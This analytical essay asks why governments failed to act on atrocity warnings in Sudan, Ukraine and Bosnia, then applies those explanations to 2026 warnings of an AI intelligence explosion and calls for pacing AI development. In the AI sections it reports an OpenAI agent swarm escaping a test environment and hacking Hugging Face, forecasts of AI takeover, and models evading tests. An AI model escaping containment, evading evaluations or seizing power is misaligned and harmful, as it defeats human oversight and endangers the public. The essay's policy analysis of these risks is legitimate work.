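He gives the institutional explanation for the difference, that officials risk more blame for a false alarm than for a miss and that no office has to decide how to respond to a warning. But this is his opinion, and his career producing warnings may have biased it.

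The company also faced a much easier decision. Moving employees out of danger protects nearly all of them, and they can return if nothing happens. Sanctions might not have stopped Russia, and imposing them before the invasion would have removed the threat meant to deter it, so their timing is weak evidence of failure. The delay in sending weapons is harder to excuse, although some governments feared that weapons would provoke Russia or fall into its hands.

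Indifference to Ukraine is an unconvincing explanation, because the same governments later did so much for it. If leaders already thought an invasion 80% likely, its arrival raised p × e × H by only a quarter, which could tip a close decision but can hardly explain such a large shift in policy. Some leaders probably trusted the warning less than its precision deserved. Others may have raised their estimate of e after Ukraine's successful defence of Kyiv showed that weapons sent there would be useful.

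### Bosnia before and after the summer of 1995

Outside governments faced the war in Bosnia for more than three years. They had evidence of abuses by August 1992, when journalists filmed emaciated prisoners in Serb-run camps. NATO carried out limited air strikes but did not begin a sustained bombing campaign until 30 August 1995.

Several things had changed that summer:

- In May, Bosnian Serb forces answered NATO air strikes by taking hundreds of UN peacekeepers hostage. The UN then moved peacekeepers away from exposed positions, which made later bombing less dangerous for them.
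- In July, Serb forces carried out the Srebrenica massacre, in a town that the UN had declared a safe area.
- Congress's vote to lift the arms embargo made it likely that the peacekeepers would leave, and President Clinton had promised American troops to help them get out.
- In August, a Croatian offensive weakened the Serb side. Late that month, a mortar shell killed dozens of people at a Sarajevo market.

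Information changed the least. Srebrenica was the worst massacre of the war and showed that the safe areas were not safe, but a shell had already killed dozens of people at a Sarajevo market in February 1994. Jentleson (2000), in *Coercive Prevention*, a study for USIP, notes that American support for air strikes rose briefly after that attack. Yet it did not lead to an air campaign like the one that followed a similar attack in the city eighteen months later.

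The expected harms had changed more. Staying out had seemed to spare the United States a dangerous commitment, but it now seemed likely to bring American troops into Bosnia anyway, to cover a humiliating retreat. Suppose a president values what bombing would achieve at 10 and the harm it would do him at 12, so he refuses. If staying out would now do him 8 in harm, bombing adds only 4, and he acts, although he has learned nothing new about the victims and cares about them no more than before.

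This also makes it hard to say whether "political will" changed in 1995. If the term means concern for Bosnians, there is little sign of a change. If it includes the political damage from inaction, as in Power's account, it clearly changed. Congress was adding to that damage and, through the same vote, making a costly withdrawal more likely. The Croatian offensive also made bombing more likely to work. Bosnia is therefore strong evidence that vague warnings weren't the explanation, but we can't use it to separate the effect of political pressure from the effects of cost and effectiveness.

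Acting earlier would also have been expensive. Jentleson cites an estimate that preventing the war would have cost outside powers $33.3 billion, compared with the $53.7 billion they spent on peacekeeping and rebuilding. Even if prevention was certain to work, a government that considered only its own spending would have had to believe war was more than 62% likely before it could expect to save money.

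### How far public opinion limits a leader

Jentleson writes that almost every study of conflict prevention blames inaction on a lack of political will, and that this is "largely true". Stated so generally, the claim could be called circular. His more useful argument is that presidents have more freedom than they think.

American leaders in the 1990s assumed voters would not tolerate casualties. Jentleson finds that opinion depended more on the purpose of the operation. Americans were more willing to support force to stop an aggressor than to remake another country's government. On Bosnia, 56% supported force when pollsters described a humanitarian purpose, but only 34% when they described internal political change. During the Kosovo war, 58% in one poll favoured air strikes, although 84% expected American casualties.

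Even after Somalia, most voters supported some form of action abroad. Just after the battle in Mogadishu, 90% agreed that the United States could not solve Somalia's political problems and should bring its troops home. Six months later, 56% wanted to find some way to help in Rwanda, though they remained reluctant to send troops.

Leaders can also change public opinion. Jentleson says that a president who argues for military action usually gains 5 to 10 percentage points of support. During the Kosovo war, Clinton told Americans that ground troops were unnecessary, yet on average slightly more people supported sending them than opposed it. Congress was also less of a barrier than it seemed. In December 1995 it criticised the deployment of American peacekeepers to Bosnia and attached conditions, but did not block it.

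Television coverage had less power than officials claimed. The journalist Warren Strobel interviewed more than a hundred policymakers, officers, journalists and others, and concluded that news coverage sways policy mainly when officials have no clear policy of their own. This fits Bosnia, where years of nightly reports did not produce a sustained campaign.

These polls are evidence about C, the political damage from acting, more than about B, the political damage from doing nothing. Someone can tell a pollster that the government should help Rwanda and never think about it again when voting. Jentleson's findings are compatible with Power's claim that no president suffered for ignoring genocide. They suggest that presidents were right to expect no punishment for standing by, but often overestimated the punishment for acting. People would usually describe the result of that overestimate as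 a lack of will, even though it is a mistake about C.

Support in polls can also disappear, as it did for the Somalia mission, which began with very high approval. Jentleson replies that voters were reacting sensibly to leaders who had no strategy, but a president deciding whether to send troops can't be sure his own strategy will look better after the first deaths.

### How the four explanations compare

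| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it | How it fares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders lacked political will | Precise warnings change little; leaders refuse workable options; political pressure changes the response | Leaders act on a better warning while the politics stays the same | Well on El Fasher, as an opposed interest, though mostly on one witness's account. Indifference fits Ukraine badly. In Bosnia pressure mattered, but so did cost |
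| Warnings were too vague | More precise warnings bring more action | Officials receive and believe a precise warning but do little | Badly in all three cases, except that doubts about timing or credibility may have caused some delay |
| Costs and effects were unclear | Leaders ask for options, and act when acting becomes cheaper or more effective | Leaders refuse cheap measures that they expect to work | Well on Bosnia and fairly well on Ukraine. On El Fasher it explains the missing UN force better than the missing public warning |
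| Institutions avoid risk | Officials discourage alarms and weaken options before leaders see them | Leaders receive every option in time and reject the strong ones | Fairly well on El Fasher, given the advice to warn once, but nobody has established who chose the weakest option. Plausible on Ukraine. Little direct evidence on Bosnia |

Vague warnings explain these cases least well, but the cases are a hard test of that explanation because outsiders were watching closely. Satellites monitored El Fasher for two years, American intelligence had unusually good access to Russian plans, and cameras were in Bosnia throughout. Vague warnings may still explain inaction over massacres that few outsiders were watching.

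Whether a lack of political will explains Britain's inaction depends on the action, so a single verdict on "the failure to act" would combine different cases. The likely veto and the difficulty of the operation are enough to explain Britain's failure to support a UN brigade for El Fasher. Its reluctance to name the UAE, however, looks like a choice.

### Why known failures give a distorted picture

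El Fasher, Ukraine and Bosnia are well known because the warnings came true. Studying only such cases makes warnings look more reliable than they were, as the recount of Harff's model showed. Graphic Online's *Africa’s atrocity prevention gap* says that someone predicted every major African atrocity of the past decade long before the killing began, but it does not count the false alarms. Meyer and colleagues' complaint that warnings are over-counted applies to such claims too.

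Studying only the crises that ended in atrocity can make governments look more negligent than they are. Suppose 100 crises each bring a warning, and each has a 50% chance of ending in atrocity if nobody acts. Governments act in 60 of them, which prevents 80% of the atrocities that would otherwise happen there. On average, 26 atrocities still occur, 20 of them in crises where governments did not act. A study of only those 26 would find inaction in about 77% of cases, although governments failed to act on only 40% of the warnings.

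| | Crises | Atrocities without action | Atrocities that happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments act | 60 | 30 | 6 |
| Governments do nothing | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 26 |

A researcher who studied only the 26 atrocities would find that governments did nothing in 20 of them, or 77%, even though they did nothing in only 40% of all the crises. The researcher would also miss the 24 atrocities that governments prevented, which are hidden among the 54 crises where governments acted and no massacre followed. In the other 30 of those crises, no massacre would have happened even if governments had done nothing.

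Choosing between explanations requires comparing failures with successes. Even if nearly every failure involved a cautious bureaucracy, that alone would not confirm the institutional explanation, because the successes may have involved equally cautious bureaucracies.

Adding a few successes to the comparison helps only a little. Graphic Online cites the Gambia, where President Yahya Jammeh refused to leave office in 2017 after losing an election. West African governments combined diplomacy with the prospect of military intervention, and he left without large-scale violence. This case shows that a regional organisation can act in time. But people remember it as a success because they think a disaster was likely, and nobody can be sure of that.

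A better study would start from a list of warnings recorded before anyone knew the outcome, and follow every one. It could draw on the Early Warning Project's annual rankings or the Yale lab's dated reports. Researchers would record what each government knew, which options it considered and what it did, including for countries where no atrocities followed. They could check whether governments acted more often when the warning was precise, the options demanded little of them or the political pressure was strong. They would still have to allow for other differences between cases. Libya and Syria, for example, differed in whether there was a UN mandate and whether the government had a powerful ally, as well as in political will.

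### Why nobody can observe the rescue that did not happen

Selecting cases better would not show what a different decision would have achieved. An MP asked Raymond whether lives would have been saved if Britain had publicly confronted the UAE. He replied, "Absolutely," then added that one cannot guess what would have happened. He had evidence that the UAE was sensitive to criticism from its allies, but he could not observe how the siege would have gone if Britain had spoken.

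Jentleson handles the problem more carefully. He argues that the UN should have sent troops to East Timor before its 1999 vote on independence, when militias were already attacking people. He sees a strong case that an early force would have limited the violence, but says nobody can be certain. He also quotes an American ambassador who believed that defending Dubrovnik from Serb shelling in 1991 might have deterred some of the later aggression in Bosnia. But he agrees with the scholar Susan Woodward that this would not have been enough alone, and that without further commitments it could have made the conflict worse.

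This uncertainty affects some explanations more than others. Researchers can check whether a warning was precise by reading it, and whether an official discouraged an alarm by looking for the email. But the claim that people died because of a lack of will also depends on what action would have achieved, and the two main estimates for Rwanda are far apart. For El Fasher, even the death toll is still uncertain by a factor of ten.

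Changes within a single case are the best substitute for the missing comparison. The pause after Resolution 2736 is valuable because the city, the attackers and the victims stayed the same while outside pressure briefly increased. If Raymond's source was right, the threat of enforcement gave tens of thousands of people time to escape. But the RSF may have stopped for another reason, such as a shortage of fuel or a need to regroup. Orders from its commanders, or messages from Abu Dhabi that week, could settle why it stopped.

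## Which explanation carries over to warnings of rapid AI acceleration

Nobody yet knows whether the current warnings of rapid AI acceleration are right, so hindsight can't make them look clearer than they are, as it can with the warnings about Rwanda. The extreme form of this acceleration is an intelligence explosion, in which years of progress take months or less. Applying explanations of failed atrocity prevention to these warnings is reasoning by analogy, and it is sound only where the conditions behind an explanation recur.

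### What the warnings predict

The predicted mechanism is a feedback loop in which AI systems do part of the research that produces better AI systems, the better systems do a larger part, and each round may go faster than the one before. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) urged people to prepare while this was still uncertain, because anyone who waits for certainty will act too late.

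In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026).

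Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was playing a growing part in building its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About two weeks later, 22 researchers published a paper on automated AI research. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that they included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises their argument.

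| Warning | Prediction | Date and confidence | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025 | An intelligence explosion | More likely than not this century; may well begin within a decade | Preparation, much of which costs little if nothing happens |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | AI development may need slowing | Conditional on a need that may never arise | Tools for slowing it |
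| Amodei, September 2026 | A swarm of agents able to take over the entire internet | A worry about the next 6 to 12 months | Outside evaluators inside companies, then coordination among democracies, then worldwide |
| Hinton, Bengio and colleagues, September 2026 | AI can do research projects that take months | By mid-2028, on "tentative" extrapolations | Information about AI research inside companies, ways to constrain it, emergency plans |

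The paper's most dramatic figure also assumes that nothing gets in the way. Progress would then become ten times faster in about eighteen months, so that a year's research would take about five weeks, according to Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026). The researchers think the explosion has not begun. Olson's *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (2026) reports that they consider it far from certain, because of limits on computing power, tasks that are hard to automate, diminishing returns and slow training runs.

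Sceptics expect those obstacles to be decisive. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises the writer Ramez Naam's case. Naam argues that AI can automate only short pieces of research, that each improvement in AI should speed up research by less than the last, and that further progress will take exponentially more computing power and money. The philosopher Toby Ord finds in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the time for each round of the loop falls rapidly towards zero. Growth that doesn't approach infinity at a fixed date could still be faster than exponential.

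Naam also saw no sign that progress was speeding up. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration it measured. But as Noahpinion points out, the report relies on Anthropic's own measure of capability and on data that outsiders can't see.

### Whether companies paused because of forecasts

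Some companies have already slowed down, and OpenAI did so because of an incident. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause model training. Stan reports that by late September it had paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI responded more mildly to the forecasts. When it endorsed the employees' letter, it placed the need for a slowdown "at some point in the future" and offered to help develop the tools, according to a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

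Anthropic is the main counterexample. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes Amodei as saying that the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents".

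The Hugging Face attack may still have contributed to the delay. In September Amodei had named it as one of his two reasons for slowing down, and told every leading AI company to act as if it had happened to them. Outsiders also can't check the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, notes that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one. The writer still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had disclosed one of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

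Anthropic's clearest response to a forecast is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei says AI cannot yet build its own successor but may soon be able to, so the rule addresses something that has not happened. It is also much weaker than the 60-to-90-day wait he wants the law to require.

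Forecasts have therefore led to some action, more than a strict reading of the atrocity cases would lead us to expect. But OpenAI reacted much like the governments that moved faster to protect El Obeid, in Sudan, after seeing what happened in El Fasher. Waiting for an incident is riskier with AI if the first serious one can't be contained.

### Unclear costs and effects carry over best

This explanation carries over only if a leader who believes the warnings and cares about the danger still cannot tell what a slowdown would prevent or what it would sacrifice, a condition that fits the AI case well.

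The benefit depends on what researchers do with the time. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work on AI safety could greatly reduce the risk, but that doesn't give a planner a number for e in the decision rule. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists what he would use the time for, including better monitoring, more thorough testing and research into what happens inside models. It adds that current methods for this research are limited and that powerful models may evade tests. A year of such work could solve the main problems or only reveal more of them.

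Even the length of the delay is uncertain. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of models would separate the start of full self-improvement from a critical level of capability. With one wait per generation, 14-day waits would total 84 days, and waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two Amodei hopes for. Both totals are upper limits, because a company could keep doing research with its previous model during each wait.

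Ord's result suggests that a minimum wait would, within his mathematics, rule out growth that shoots towards infinity, because the time for each round could not fall to zero. That would give some protection against the most extreme scenario, but very little against a tenfold acceleration.

The harm from slowing down is just as hard to estimate. A slowdown would postpone any medical cures that faster AI research might bring, and the people who died waiting for them would be victims too. Military rescue has no close equivalent to this harm. Slowing down also has a commercial cost. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and according to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that this probably gave up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the training delay became news, but index funds had to buy the stock that day,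 so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

The cost of slowing down and the harm it averts also depend on whether rivals slow down. Suppose the potential harm is 100. A company that slows down alone loses its lead, at a cost of 10, and averts only 10% of the harm because the others carry on. Its threshold is 10 ÷ 10, or 100%, so it never slows down. If its rivals slow down too, it keeps its lead, the cost falls to 4, and the slowdown averts 40% of the harm. The threshold is then 4 ÷ 40, or 10%. The numbers are invented, but they show how a company could sincerely call for a collective slowdown and reasonably refuse to go first.

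*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, compares several ways to slow American AI companies. It favours a legal limit on risk enforced by outside assessors, such as less than 1% existential risk per month. A company that stayed just under that limit every month would run a risk of about 11% a year. The group admits that such a limit needs more preparation than its other options and may be hard to carry out competently. If assessors could measure risk that precisely, governments could also estimate how much risk a slowdown would avert, which would remove much of this uncertainty.

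Uncertainty about a slowdown is a poor reason not to prepare for one. Requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does would cost little and help a government judge every later step. If the harm is set at 100, and a reporting rule costs 0.1 and averts only 2% of the harm by letting a government react sooner, the rule is worth its cost when the probability of harm is above 0.1 ÷ 2, or 5%.

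### Political will carries over as an opposed interest

A lack of will explains inaction on AI only if leaders understand the warning, have an option they expect to work, and refuse it because of what they would lose. Indifference to distant victims fits much of the American record on genocide, but it does not carry over to AI, because an intelligence explosion would endanger leaders' own voters and could end their hold on power.

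An opposed interest fits better here. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the proposed slowdown in September 2026 because "whoever wins AI wins". This is a single remark, reported second-hand. But he made it before anyone knew the outcome, so to that extent it is not circular to claim that he was unwilling.

Later writers could still infer Trump's will from the outcome, even though his reasons for refusing to slow AI down in 2026 will be the same whatever happens. If an AI system escapes control in 2028, they will probably say he lacked the will to act, but if nothing goes wrong, they may credit him with good judgement.

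Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He also says that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, advocated steps similar to embedding outside evaluators in companies. So the administration accepted measures that left American companies free to go at full speed and rejected the one that would have slowed them. Someone trying to win a race would make those choices, but so would someone who cared a great deal about the danger and thought a Chinese lead would be worse. A high estimate of C would explain the second person's choices.

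A joint slowdown that each country could verify would help separate these possibilities. If a president refused it even though China had accepted and inspectors could detect cheating, fear of losing the race would no longer explain his refusal. GovAI reports that Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors want governments to work out in advance how to verify such agreements. For now the test is a long way off, partly because the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development.

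The companies also have an interest in not slowing down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, and was preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. He is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. His objection doesn't depend on anyone being insincere, since executives who fear an intelligence explosion can still earn a great deal by reaching it first.

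Political pressure may be changing leaders' incentives. In November Hinton warned that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act, and the congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. In Power's account, leaders ignored genocide because nobody punished them for it. If the American government changes course as these demands grow, while the forecasts and the available options stay the same, that would be good evidence that the earlier obstacle was political.

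### Vagueness matters more than it did in El Fasher

This explanation carries over to AI if officials lack information they need to choose a response and would do more with it. AI warnings are more precise than many atrocity warnings about who is involved, because the few companies building the most advanced systems are well known. They are much less precise about when rapid acceleration might happen and how likely it is.

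The main reason is that no base rate exists. Harff could count how often past wars and regime collapses led to mass killing, but no AI system has ever set off an intelligence explosion, so forecasters must extrapolate from trends and argue about whether they will last. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecasts illustrate how imprecise the results can be. In their paper, they say that an explosion may well begin within a decade, or by about 2035. In their newsletter summary, Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they say that people should expect a century's worth of technological progress in ten years, and that the acceleration may begin "before the decade is out".

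Forecasts from late 2026 have shorter timelines but still differ. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows them closely, writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the chance of AI able to fully automate AI research arriving in 2027 is somewhat below 50%. He says he disagrees with the AI Futures Project on this, which implies that the group puts the chance at 50% or higher. Christiano (2026), a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, warns in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that AI systems might try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. He also puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50%, but only if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

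These forecasts are of different events under different conditions, so their average would have no clear meaning. An official could still use them to set a range. If he thinks the chance of a disaster is somewhere between 3% and 40%, a measure that is justified when the chance is at least 2% passes, and one that requires at least 60% does not. Vagueness is an obstacle only for measures with thresholds between 3% and 40%.

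Officials must also decide whom to believe. When Anthropic warned in June that self-improvement could come before most institutions were ready, some researchers saw it as hype. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that sceptics can read such statements as business strategy. Meyer and colleagues found that highly credible outsiders help make conflict warnings persuasive, and METR seems to have helped in the same way here. Mowshowitz complains that people revised their forecasts only after METR's report, although the companies had been describing the same acceleration for months.

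That change of opinion suggests that more credible evidence makes a difference, at least to forecasters. It is less clear that it would sway politicians. Trump already takes AI's power for granted in his reported reason for refusing a slowdown, so a more precise forecast might strengthen his wish to win. Vagueness is a more plausible reason for inaction here than it was in El Fasher, where officials had detailed warnings, but it doesn't explain the only refusal with a reason on record.

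### Risk-averse institutions are the weakest match

In Rwanda, officials kept Dallaire's cable from the Security Council. The institutional explanation carries over fully to AI only if officials expect more blame for a needless pause than for a missed warning, and if that expectation keeps warnings or options from reaching leaders. Warnings have reached leaders, since the heads of AI companies published theirs and the president answered. Officials may still be holding back options, as they may have done in Britain over El Fasher, but establishing that would require internal papers.

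The explanation based on unequal blame carries over more plausibly, especially to companies. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. An executive who delays a model because of a warning that proves false can expect shareholders to ask why. If he doesn't delay and an intelligence explosion goes badly, he shares the blame with every other company and with the governments that let them continue, and in the worst case nobody survives to blame them.

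Blame works differently when people can trace a smaller incident to one company, as they could trace the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI. That could help explain why a breach stopped OpenAI's training when forecasts had not, but if OpenAI learned from the breach, that would explain it equally well.

Legal liability can increase what an executive loses by missing a warning. Suppose he loses 40 from a needless pause and 10 from a missed warning, so he pauses only if the warning is more than 40 ÷ 50, or 80%, likely to be right. If the prospect of a lawsuit adds 30 to the loss from a missed warning, that threshold falls to 40 ÷ 80, or 50%. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even when they have complied with AI laws. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but thinks liability isn't enough by itself. One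 reason may be that a court can't collect full damages for a catastrophe if they exceed what the company is worth.

It is unclear which choice about AI is the cautious one for government officials. In 1994, the safe option for an official was to keep troops at home. A regulator today might fear blame for holding back American industry, or for approving a model that then attacked a hospital. If the second fear is stronger, aversion to risk would lead the regulator to restrain AI, whereas in the atrocity cases it led officials not to act.

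Political institutions are also slow, and this problem carries over to AI warnings much better than fear of blame does. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Treebeard, a tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In Rwanda, 85 days passed between Dallaire's cable and the genocide. If AI progress became ten times faster, a government that took that long to respond to a warning would face systems that had advanced as much as they would have in more than two years at the earlier pace.

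Governments could reduce this delay by agreeing on a response beforehand. Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors suggest monitoring the riskiest AI research and building in the option to shut it down. They also warn, according to Exame, that badly designed rules could let a government slow down every company except its favourite. A legislator who cares about the danger could therefore have good reason to hesitate to grant such powers.
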